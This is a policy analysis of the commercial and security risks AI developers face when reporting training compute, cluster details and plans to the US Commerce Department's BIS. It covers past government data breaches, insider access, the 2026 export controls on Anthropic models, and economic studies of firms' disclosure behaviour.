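A competitor can't tell from the leaked total how the developer divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The split affects the cost because reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently. Suppose half of the 3 × 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, and the other half to pretraining at 40 percent. The run would then cost about $1.05 billion instead of $420 million. The estimate of the model's size would also be wrong, because only the pretraining half belongs in the formula.

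A rival that knew a model's total training compute, but not how it was split between pretraining and later training, could badly misjudge the developer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training. New reasoning techniques then made later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million. Someone who saw only that GPT-5's total was lower than GPT-4.5's might have concluded that OpenAI was running out of chips or losing confidence in large models.

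A compute figure can just as easily make a rival's model look stronger than it is. GPT-4.5 was very large, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI seemed to consider it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A competitor that had learned GPT-4.5's compute before its release would probably have overestimated the threat.

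The total also leaves out training data and algorithms, which a competitor would most like to copy. It can be ambiguous too, because a developer that uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one could reasonably include or exclude the compute used to train the large model. To interpret the figure, a competitor would need to know which method the regulator had specified.

### What outsiders can already estimate

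The damage a leak can do depends on how much it adds to what rivals already know. When a developer publishes its compute, or enough detail to calculate it, Epoch AI considers its own estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, with 90 percent confidence. When it has to make larger assumptions, the factor is 10. For its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, the factor is 31, so an estimate of 10^26 operations has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

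When a developer discloses little about a model's training, Epoch AI can estimate the compute used by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. The estimate will be too high if the developer's methods are unusually efficient.

A leaked compute figure would add almost nothing to what a rival knows about a model like Llama 3.1, but it could add a lot for a closed model. The gain is smaller if the rival mainly wants to know the model's size. For a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, size grows with the square root of compute, so a 31-fold error in compute becomes a 5.6-fold error in size, and a 3-fold error becomes a 1.7-fold error.

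A rival that knows a developer's hardware can also estimate an upper limit on its training compute. In 100 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 50 percent utilisation can do about 4 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. If the rival knows the developer had no bigger cluster, it can rule out much of the speculative range. It can also test the finished model and compare it with the rival's own models, so its estimate is probably better than Epoch AI's.

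Hardware is much easier to estimate than individual runs, because large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. The group counts a site's cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. It uses that figure to work out how much power the computers use, then estimates the number of chips from the power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the threshold for clusters in the 2024 rule, would draw about 145 megawatts by these formulas.

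At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI reckons that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its first analysis of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

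Other trackers sometimes disagree with Epoch AI. *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. It covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

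Competitors can buy estimates as well as use free ones. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centres to companies for business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A rival that buys the model would learn little from a report of a large site's location and approximate power. It might still learn who was using the site, which can be hard to find out because developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies and often keep the arrangements secret.

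### Which leaks would change a rival's decisions

The four main kinds of information that BIS could have collected differ greatly in value. The damage figures below are order-of-magnitude guesses for a single leak of one large developer's information to a capable competitor.

| Reported item | Decision it would affect most | What outsiders know already | How long it stays valuable | Possible damage |
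|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the next six months | Release dates and prices | Rumours, construction progress | Until launch | $200 million |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Release dates | Very little | Until launch | $100 million |
| A cluster's size, location and user | Chip purchases | Size and location, often; user, less often | About a year | $20 million |
| A finished run's total compute | Balance between chips and researchers | Within a factor of 3 to 31 | Up to a year | $10 million |

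Plans would be the most useful information to a competitor because developers compete closely on timing. Between 7 August 2025 and 9 June 2026, a new model took the top score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities seven times, or about once every six weeks. A report of six months of plans would therefore cover about four changes of leader. If a rival knew that a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would start on 1 January on 100,000 H100s, it could work out that the run would finish around the end of March. It could then bring forward its own launch, cut prices or sign customers to long contracts before the new model arrived. If the new model would have brought in an extra $500 million a month, and the rival's response cut that by a fifth for two months, the developer would lose $200 million.

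The same warning would come too late for the rival to build a matching data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, even the largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, but that is still usually much longer than six months. The rival could rent more chips, if any were available.

Test results for an unreleased model are nearly as valuable to a competitor. Strong results would encourage it to hurry, while from a failed safety test it might infer that the launch would slip and it had more time. Once the model is on sale, anyone can run most of the same tests. A description of how testers got the model to behave dangerously stays sensitive until the developer fixes the problem, but leaking it would be a greater risk to the public than to the developer's sales.

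Anthropic's dealings with METR may show which secrets a developer considers most important. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that lists data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks to faster progress. A month later, Anthropic published its loss curve. This fits the idea that a competitor would gain more from knowing what limits Anthropic's research than from seeing the curve, because knowing the limits would help it decide whether to buy chips or hire researchers. But Anthropic also had policy reasons to publish the curve, so the comparison is only suggestive.

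A cluster report would matter most if it revealed a deal outsiders didn't know about, because a competitor might then reserve chips or power before the developer could expand further. Security is a separate concern. Cloud companies disclose little about how their data centres operate, and Sastry and colleagues warn that government demands for access could give attackers new ways in.

A finished run's total is the least useful of the four by itself, but a rival could learn more by combining it with other figures, such as those in OpenAI's loss chart. In the earlier example, ten times more compute lowered the loss by 0.05. If the loss fell by 0.1 between two models and a leak showed that the second used ten times more compute, better methods or data must have caused the other half of the drop. The rival would then know that it could gain a lot from research, but not what OpenAI had discovered.

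The loss chart may have been more useful to competitors than any single compute total. Raschka took it as evidence that pretraining hasn't yet plateaued, which a company needs to know before it orders chips for a bigger run. Because OpenAI disclosed this information itself, a later leak of the same facts would not harm it.

A competitor would learn less from a bare notice that a run will exceed 10^26 operations than from anything in the table, and such notices are becoming less informative. Epoch AI projected that tens to hundreds of models would exceed that threshold by 2030. By then, only a notice from an unexpected company would be news to a competitor.

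### How quickly the information ages

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year when Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5 in 2025. At that pace, a run that set the record would use a fifth as much compute as the largest run a year later. The record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months, so a site that held the record would have less than a third of the record capacity after a year.

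Competitors also catch up without leaks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. This finding covers only one area of ability and only some of a leading lab's rivals, but it suggests that many technical secrets lose much of their commercial value within a year.

The cost of a leak therefore depends heavily on its timing. If the developer in the example reported its plans in January and launched the model in May, a leak in February could cost it $200 million, while the same leak in June might cost almost nothing. Under the rule for deciding whether to report, a guarantee that cut the chance of an early leak from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would be worth $3 million to this developer. The same reduction would be worth only $150,000 if the developer were reporting the total compute of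 a finished run.

Old compute totals can still be useful to a competitor as a series, so a regulator's full set of reports is more useful than the latest one alone. Five years of figures would show how fast a developer had increased its compute, and a rival could use them to guess the size of the next training run.

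## How data given to governments has leaked or been turned against firms

Past breaches of business information that the US government held in confidence are the best evidence of how likely a leak is. Hackers have broken into several agencies that hold such information, including BIS. Investigators often couldn't establish what the hackers took, and there is no public evidence that a competitor gained from these breaches. AI developers have suffered more visible harm when agencies used their powers against them without leaking anything.

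### Five intrusions

| System | What intruders took | Company secrets among it | Known gain to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS office computers, 2006 | Unknown, no evidence of theft | Unknown | None |
| SEC's EDGAR filing system, 2016 | Thousands of filings | Yes, unannounced earnings | None, though traders profited |
| Commerce Department email, 2023 | Data from email accounts | None publicly identified | None |
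| CISA's chemical security tool, 2024 | Unknown, no evidence of theft | The tool held plants' security plans | None |
| Treasury Department, 2024 | Unclassified documents | Unknown | None |

The hack of EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the only clear case of stolen company secrets. Companies can send EDGAR a test filing to check that it will accept the real one, and some included actual quarterly earnings that they had not yet announced. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker copied these files and passed them to traders, who used them to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

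The trading profits averaged about $26,000 per announcement and came mostly from other investors rather than from the companies. The SEC charged the hacker, six traders and two trading companies, but no competitor of the firms whose files the hacker took. A thief with a developer's training plans might also find it easier to trade shares in chip makers than to sell the plans to another AI company. The SEC didn't disclose the intrusion until September 2017, so the companies had no chance to respond for about a year.

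The 2023 intrusion hit the Commerce Department, which would have received the compute reports, seven months before BIS sent its survey. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. A second flaw let the hackers use the key to open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. They got into accounts at 22 organisations, including the mailbox of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The 2024 rule called for notifications by email, so if it had been in force, a similar attack could have exposed every developer's list of planned training runs.

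Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Commerce hadn't bought the premium licence that included detailed logs, so it couldn't look back at what the intruders had done. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the missing logs hampered its assessment. The State Department, which had paid for the logs, discovered the attack. A developer's report could also be held on a competitor's servers, since Commerce's email ran on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft develops AI models itself.

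An intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool in January 2024. Chemical plants had used the tool to report their dangerous chemicals, their security weaknesses and their plans for fixing them. This information most closely resembles the answers to BIS's questions about how developers protect their weights. CISA (2024) told the companies that it had encrypted all the data, and that it had found no evidence that the intruder copied any of it or got beyond the device through which users connected.

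A notice to Congress, which Senator Grassley (2025) later published, was less reassuring. The tool was so old that CISA could not rule out access or theft with high confidence. Copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same environment, although CISA believed the intruder couldn't see them. CISA hadn't identified the attacker. But the notice also said that much of the information about the plants might already be public, so a theft might have done them little harm.

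CISA wrote to the companies almost five months after discovering the intrusion. If a six-month AI training plan leaked and the developer was told that late, a rival or saboteur could already have used most of it. The chemical programme's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, but the government still held the companies' files when the intrusion happened. If the DPA lapses, BIS could likewise still hold reports that it no longer has the power to request.

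In the Treasury case, hackers got in through a software supplier and reached several workstations. *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (Associated Press, 2024) reported that the department gave no details about the documents. Lyngaas later reported in *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* that the hackers had breached the office that reviews foreign investments. Section 721 of the DPA legally binds officials to protect company filings, but it does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. It isn't publicly known whether the hackers took any of these filings.

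### How likely a leak from Commerce might be

BIS has had at least one serious intrusion. On 13 July 2006 a senior BIS official was locked out of his computer, and over the following weeks investigators found signs of infection on 32 BIS computers. Jarrell (2007), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress on Commerce's behalf that staff had searched eight months of firewall logs without finding when the intruders first got in. Commerce had no evidence that BIS had lost data, although one computer seemed to be preparing files to send out when staff isolated it.

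The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to replace hundreds of computers and cut off internet access after hackers broke in, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. Security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked* that makers of encryption hardware had to give BIS detailed designs to get export licences. He had no way of knowing whether the intruders had reached them.

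There is no well-known case of a firm's answers to a BIS industry survey leaking. This is mildly reassuring, since BIS has run such surveys for decades, but it doesn't rule out the risk assumed in the earlier examples. If each survey had a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of no leaks in fifty surveys would be 36 percent. A small leak might also never become public, and older surveys on subjects such as machine parts were less attractive targets than a leading AI developer's plans.

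The known breaches are a minimum count, and they can't show how often government databases are breached, because the list leaves out databases that nobody has broken into and breaches that nobody has noticed. CISA's chemical tool, for example, had collected data for more than 16 years before the intrusion, which works out to about 6 percent a year. That rate can't be applied to government databases in general, since the tool is on the list only because someone broke into it.

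Counting intrusions at Commerce avoids part of this problem, because Commerce is relevant whether or not anyone has hacked it. The department has had at least three publicly known intrusions in about 20 years: the 2006 attack on BIS, a breach of one of its bureaus that it confirmed in December 2020, during the SolarWinds hacking campaign, and the 2023 email theft. At that rate, if a report stays valuable for six months, there is a 7 or 8 percent chance of a known intrusion somewhere in the department during that time.

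Most intrusions would probably miss the report. If one in five reached it, and one in five of those led to a competitor getting it while it was still useful, the chance of harm would be about 0.3 percent. For training plans worth $200 million, the expected leak cost would be about $600,000. Both one-in-five figures are guesses, and the calculation leaves out undetected intrusions and insiders. Still, known hacking alone doesn't easily justify an estimate as high as 2 percent.

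Investigators linked the Commerce email theft and the Treasury intrusion to China, so a stolen report would most likely reach a Chinese developer rather than an American one. American companies would risk prosecution for knowingly using stolen government files, a risk that is much smaller for Chinese companies. But there is no public evidence that Chinese intelligence has passed an American developer's reports to Chinese AI companies. A developer that is several months behind a rival might also care more about how to steal the rival's weights than about its launch date.

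### Insiders with lawful access

People who are allowed to read a report can pass it on without hacking anything. In the clearest American case, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated with Boeing over tanker aircraft in the early 2000s and then took a job there. She later admitted giving Boeing what she believed was a competitor's confidential pricing data, and received a nine-month prison sentence in 2004. The tanker deal collapsed in the scandal, so it's unclear how much Boeing gained.

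An official who has read five developers' training plans will remember roughly who is building what, and can take that knowledge to a new employer without copying a file. The few people who understand such reports well are also people AI developers want to hire. Elizabeth Kelly, for example, directed the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that Kelly passed on anything about OpenAI, but a developer deciding what to report has to consider that the officials who read it might later work for a competitor.

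Federal law generally restricts how former officials lobby their old agencies more than it restricts which companies they join. The DPA's criminal penalty should still apply after an official leaves the government, but a violation would be hard to prove if the former official only advised a new employer to launch a model in March instead of May. A rule against working at two labs at once, like the one proposed for outside evaluators, would not stop an official from changing jobs after reading the reports.

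The 2025 disputes over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut government spending, concerned a different conflict of interest. Elon Musk led DOGE while running several companies, including the AI developer xAI. DOGE staff gained access to internal systems at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which in 2021 had ordered Apple, Google, PayPal and others to describe their payment businesses. Musk's social media company X was preparing its own payment service.

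Unions also sued to keep DOGE out of the Labor Department's systems, partly because the department held records about investigations of Musk's companies and their competitors. A federal judge refused an emergency order in February 2025 because the unions hadn't shown they had standing. Daniel Berulis, an employee of the National Labor Relations Board, alleged that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the agency's network after DOGE staff arrived. The board's case files can include companies' confidential business information. The agency denied that DOGE had been given access at the time and said it had found no breach.

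These disputes are mostly about access. There appears to be no public proof that Musk's companies received or used a rival's data, and the White House said that Musk would step aside from conflicts of interest. But a developer can't easily verify such a promise. Section 705(d) wouldn't help either, because an official who only reads a report at work hasn't disclosed it. If DOGE staff had been able to open OpenAI's answers to BIS, OpenAI would have had good reason to worry, even if the staff never did anything improper.

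A developer that trusts BIS's permanent staff may still doubt a confidentiality guarantee, because it has to report before it knows whether it can trust the people a future president will bring into government.

### When the government uses its own powers

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against an AI developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to open its technology to unrestricted military use (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to unchecked government use of AI, and the company refused the demand.

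The Pentagon doesn't appear to have carried out the DPA threat. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute was still unresolved in June, when Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon relied on a compute report, but the episode showed developers that the law under which they had answered BIS's survey could also support much more intrusive demands.

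The next action came on 12 June 2026, when BIS sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company shared its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models with any foreign national, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic took both models offline for every customer, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

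The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reasons for the export controls. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the company's complaint that the letter hadn't specified the national security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who said that the way Anthropic handled vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, described as a review of the national security concerns.

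BIS evidently didn't need a compute report to issue this order. Cyber Security News (2026) traced the concerns to NSA reviewers and to executives at Amazon, who worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but develops competing models. Hiding training runs from BIS would not have protected a developer from this order, because the government learned about the problem from people who had tested or used the models.

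That weakens the case for hiding a run, because only the consequences of the report itself count against reporting. But even unlikely consequences can matter. If each of the two models had earned $250 million a month, an invented figure, 18 days offline would have cost Anthropic about $300 million. In the earlier example, a guarantee of secrecy stopped affecting the firm's decision once the regulatory consequences exceeded $900,000. The expected loss would reach that figure if a report raised the chance of a similar order by 0.3 percentage points.

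Reporting might also lower that chance. The official complained about lost trust, and a developer that had kept BIS informed for years might have got a phone call instead of a letter. But Anthropic already worked closely with parts of the government, and this didn't prevent the order. A developer with worse relations might reasonably expect harsher treatment, and so have more to fear from what it reported.

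Reports about computing clusters could have more predictable consequences. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued new export controls on advanced computing, including some remote uses of foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could use firms' answers about their clusters to decide which arrangements to investigate under the new rule, without sharing those answers outside the agency.

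In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Federal law explicitly exempts documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena from FOIA, so in that respect they are better protected from rivals than answers to a BIS survey. But the FTC collects them to decide whether to take action against the companies.

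One government agency might obtain information that a firm gave another in confidence. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the FTC, investigating a paper company's acquisitions, wanted figures that the company had reported to the Census Bureau. The law barred the bureau from handing them over, but the Supreme Court let the FTC demand the copies in the company's own files. Congress changed the census law the following year to protect such copies.

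The DPA has no equivalent protection. An FTC lawyer could ask a developer for its copy of what it reported to BIS, without BIS breaking its promise of confidentiality. The firm could then face an enforcement case based on the report, even if its rivals never saw it.

Developers have even less certainty about how officials might use what they learn from the voluntary review of new frontier models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treated as a licensing system in practice. A developer can read section 705(d) before answering a BIS survey, but the review's framework is unpublished, so the developer can't tell whether the information it volunteers about a model will help the model get released or give officials a reason to stop it.

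## What studies of other firms show about secrecy and reporting

BIS expected its rule to cover at most 15 companies, too few for a statistical study of why firms report or withhold information. Researchers in accounting and finance have much larger samples, and a few have found cases where firms' information became more or less public while their paperwork stayed about the same. Most of these cases involve public rather than confidential reports, which greatly affects what they imply for AI developers.

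### European companies that stay small

Most European countries make a private company publish more of its accounts once it passes certain limits on assets, sales and employees. In the UK and Germany, a small company publishes only a shortened balance sheet, while a medium-sized one must also publish an income statement, which shows how profitable it is. In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (2018), Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya looked for companies that kept themselves just below the limits. They used about 504,000 asset, sales and employee figures from 12 countries between 2003 and 2011, each within 2 percent of a limit.

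Companies of every size generally have to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities, so passing the limit adds little paperwork. A company that passes it must, however, make its profits public. Larger companies must also hire an outside auditor, and in some countries the limit for this is slightly different. Bernard and colleagues could therefore compare the fear of publicity with the cost of an audit, typically about 6 percent of a small company's earnings.

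An estimated 8 percent or more of companies that would otherwise have been just above a size limit stayed below it to avoid publishing an income statement, and about 4 percent did so to avoid an audit. Having to publish a cash flow statement made little difference, although preparing one also takes work. When the UK raised its asset limit from £2.8 million to £3.26 million in 2009, companies stopped clustering below the old figure, so the limit must have caused the clustering.

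Staying small was expensive. Companies that held down their assets gave up about 6.5 percent of those assets on average. For example, a British company could sell £182,000 of unpaid customer invoices at a discount and repay debts with the cash, which would cost it £5,460 to £7,280, or 7 to 9 percent of a typical company's income.

The best evidence that these companies feared competitors reading their accounts comes from 2007, when a European directive made filings available electronically. Until then, a competitor in many countries had to visit a local registry for a paper copy. Bernard and colleagues found statistically significant avoidance of income statement rules from 2007 onwards but not before, while companies avoided audits in both periods. The directive made rivals more likely to read the accounts without changing what was in them, and a confidentiality guarantee is meant to reduce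 that same risk. The test isn't conclusive, since some companies may have avoided publication before 2007 in numbers too small to detect.

It is less clear whom the companies were hiding from. Customers who see a high profit might ask for lower prices, and employees might ask for a raise. Bernard and colleagues point out that growing and profitable companies were the most likely to stay below the limit, although such companies usually want suppliers to know how well they are doing. But the British companies in this test faced the audit and publication rules at the same asset limit, so some may have been avoiding auditors. In a survey by Minnis and Shroff that the paper cites, managers of very small European companies worried about competitors more often than about customers, suppliers or relatives, which supports the view that companies were hiding from competitors.

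The 8 percent is probably too low, because a company has to exceed two of the three limits for two years in a row before stricter rules apply. Only about a third of the companies just above the asset limit had to publish an income statement. Bernard and colleagues estimate that at least 24 percent of the companies that would have had to publish one avoided doing so.

Even so, most companies didn't go to this trouble. Dedman and Lennox, whose earlier study the paper describes, looked at medium-sized British companies that could pay between £100 and £250 to keep their sales and costs out of the public accounts. Nearly half didn't do so. Fear of competitors evidently varies a great deal between companies, so an average is a poor guide to any one of them.

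### Investors who tell the regulator but not the market

Short sellers face rules that are closer to confidential compute reporting. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Since November 2012, an investor in the European Union has had to tell the regulator when a short position reaches 0.2 percent of a company's shares, and at every further 0.1 percent. At 0.5 percent, the position and the investor's name also become public.

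*Flying Under the Radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2016) used the German regulator's confidential records and found that positions piled up just below 0.5 percent. Investors kept positions of 0.4 to 0.5 percent for 22 to 55 percent longer than positions in neighbouring bands, and were 20 to 34 percent less likely to increase them. This happened only when an investor approached 0.5 percent for the first time. Investors whose positions had already been public didn't hesitate in the same way.

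An investor whose position grows from 0.39 to 0.40 percent has to file another confidential report, while one whose position grows from 0.49 to 0.50 percent must also disclose it publicly. Investors' extra hesitation to cross 0.5 percent is therefore mostly about publicity. Those just below that threshold had all already reported their positions to the regulator, so they are a good example of people who share information with a government but keep it from everyone else.

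The investors' motive is less certain than their behaviour. The 2016 draft suggested that they feared losing access to the managers of the companies they bet against. The published version, *Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021), concluded that they wanted to stop competitors from reverse-engineering profitable strategies. The hedge fund industry also focused its objections on public disclosure. Its trade body, the Managed Funds Association, commissioned Copenhagen Economics (2021) to study specifically the rule on public disclosure by individual investors. But the association may simply have chosen the rule it thought it could change.

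Large investors in the United States report their shareholdings to the SEC every quarter. The SEC publishes these reports, but hedge funds can ask it to keep some holdings confidential for up to a year. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues studied confidential holdings from 1999 to 2007 in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*. They found that funds with large, risky portfolios and unusual strategies asked for confidentiality more often, and that the shares they hid performed better for up to twelve months. In 2013, Aragon, Hertzel and Shi also found that holdings earned unusually high returns while they were confidential.

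The hidden positions also tended to take longer to build. If other traders learn that a fund is still buying, they can push up the price before it finishes. An AI developer that is still reserving chips or electricity has a similar reason to keep its plans quiet, even from companies that don't train models. The hedge fund evidence covers only funds that asked to delay disclosure. It shows that some of their secrets were valuable, but not that the funds would have broken the law if the SEC had refused.

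### Companies that file in private before selling shares

Before a company sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a long document about its business and finances with the SEC. Until 2012, most American companies had to make this document public from the start. Companies that then withdrew the offering, as about one in five did between 1985 and 2000, had let competitors see the document without raising any money.

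The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue file draft offering documents confidentially. A company that went ahead had to publish the drafts at least 21 days before it began presenting the offering to investors. The Act also let these companies sound out large investors in private and reduced their paperwork, for instance by requiring two years of audited accounts instead of three. The SEC reviewed filings whether or not they were public, so confidentiality only limited what others could see.

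In *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) estimated that the Act led to 21 more IPOs a year, an increase of 25 percent. They compared the United States with five other countries between 2001 and early 2014, and examined 258 American IPOs by smaller companies from the two years before the Act and the two years after. IPOs rose by 78 percent among companies that spent money on research and by 12 percent among the rest. The researchers concluded that secrecy had mattered more than lighter paperwork, because research-intensive companies have more to lose when competitors read their plans.

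But research-intensive companies were no more likely to file confidentially than companies without research spending (about 89 percent compared with 91 percent). Almost all companies may have chosen confidential filing simply because it was free. Research-intensive companies were more likely to hold private talks with investors (74 percent compared with 54 percent), but those talks have benefits besides secrecy.

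The drug industry is a bigger problem for the estimate. Its IPOs rose from 15 in the two years before the Act to 61 in the two years after, while all other industries added only ten. An index of biotechnology shares rose 84 percent after the Act passed, compared with 34 percent for the S&P 500. Many drug companies would therefore probably have gone public without it. Dambra and colleagues tried to remove this effect statistically, but still called their results preliminary. They were also puzzled that software IPOs rose only from 28 to 34, since technology companies should have a lot to keep secret.

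Other researchers disagreed about whether the Act had any effect on the number of IPOs. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* examined 213 IPOs by companies covered by the Act and found no increase. It also found that legal, accounting and underwriting fees hadn't fallen, so the lighter paperwork may have saved companies less than Congress had hoped.

A dissertation by Cheng (2015), *Going Public Privately*, separates the effects of secrecy and lighter paperwork more clearly. Some small American companies already had lighter paperwork before 2012, so the Act gave them only confidentiality. Foreign companies could already file confidentially, so some of them gained only the lighter paperwork. Cheng found that confidentiality raised the rate at which public filings ended in a completed IPO by 56 percent and the number of completed IPOs by 54 percent, while lighter paperwork had no effect.

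If these figures are right, companies going public cared about secrecy and hardly at all about the forms. There are two reasons for doubt. First, companies that give up during the confidential stage never appear in the public records, so those that do appear will look more successful even if secrecy helped none of them. This can't explain the rise in completed IPOs. Second, the boom in drug companies might explain that rise. The companies that gained only confidentiality were small and American, and most of the smallest American companies that went public after the Act were drug companies. Comparing them with small companies in other countries may not fully remove the effect of the boom.

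Cheng also argues that early publicity can hurt a company without helping a competitor. The online coupon company Groupon, for example, suffered lasting damage to its reputation when journalists criticised the accounting in its filing. A guarantee that its report will stay out of the newspapers might appeal to an AI developer for the same reason, even if it isn't worried about competitors.

In July 2017 the SEC extended confidential filing to companies of any size. It didn't extend the lighter paperwork allowed for smaller companies, as JD Supra noted, so large companies gained only secrecy. AI developers resemble these large companies more than they resemble small drug makers. Gallagher (2019), in *Going Public Secretly*, found no noticeable increase in IPOs during the first year. A modest effect would have been hard to see, though, because one year is a short test and few private companies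 have revenue above $1.07 billion, which was the limit for confidential filing just before the change.

The promise to large companies was also weaker. The 2012 Act explicitly exempted smaller companies' drafts from FOIA requests, whereas the SEC promised large companies confidentiality "subject to the provisions of applicable law" and pointed to exemption 4 in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). Still, the most likely explanation for the lack of response is that large companies decide whether to go public for much bigger reasons than three months of secrecy. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, such a company is outside the window in which a guarantee can change its decision.

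Regulation in general doesn't seem to explain much of the shortage of IPOs either. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated that regulatory costs accounted for only a small fraction of the decline in American IPOs.

### When employees can't take secrets to a rival

Companies also learn each other's secrets by hiring each other's staff. Some American state courts have adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets a company stop a former employee from taking a job at a competitor if the job would inevitably involve using its trade secrets. States adopted it at different times, so Li, Lin and Zhang could compare companies in states that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere (*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, 2018).

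Companies responded by revealing less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in industries where new competitors could easily enter. The analysis covered more than 28,000 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to Asian Scientist's *Deciding How Much To Disclose*. Zhang explained that once competitors could no longer learn secrets from new employees, they would study public reports more closely, so each disclosure became more harmful to the company making it.

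This fits the earlier point that a government leak does less damage when a secret is likely to get out anyway. If the chance of losing a secret through employees falls from one half to one quarter, the risk added by a report rises by 50 percent. Many leading AI developers are based in California, where courts have rejected the doctrine and the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so they should worry less about reports than similar companies in stricter states, at least when many employees know the information. For a secret that only a few people know, such as the results of an unfinished safety test, a report could still add a lot of risk.

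Later research on the same court decisions found that companies disclosed less of some kinds of information and more of others. *The effect of trade secrets law on stock price synchronicity* (2021) found that companies also put less proprietary information in their annual reports. But *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that they published earnings forecasts more often and further ahead, especially if they did a lot of research.

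*The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and made up for it by disclosing more information of other kinds. An AI developer might similarly refuse to describe a new training method but readily report how many operations a training run used, if it thinks the number would reveal little to competitors.

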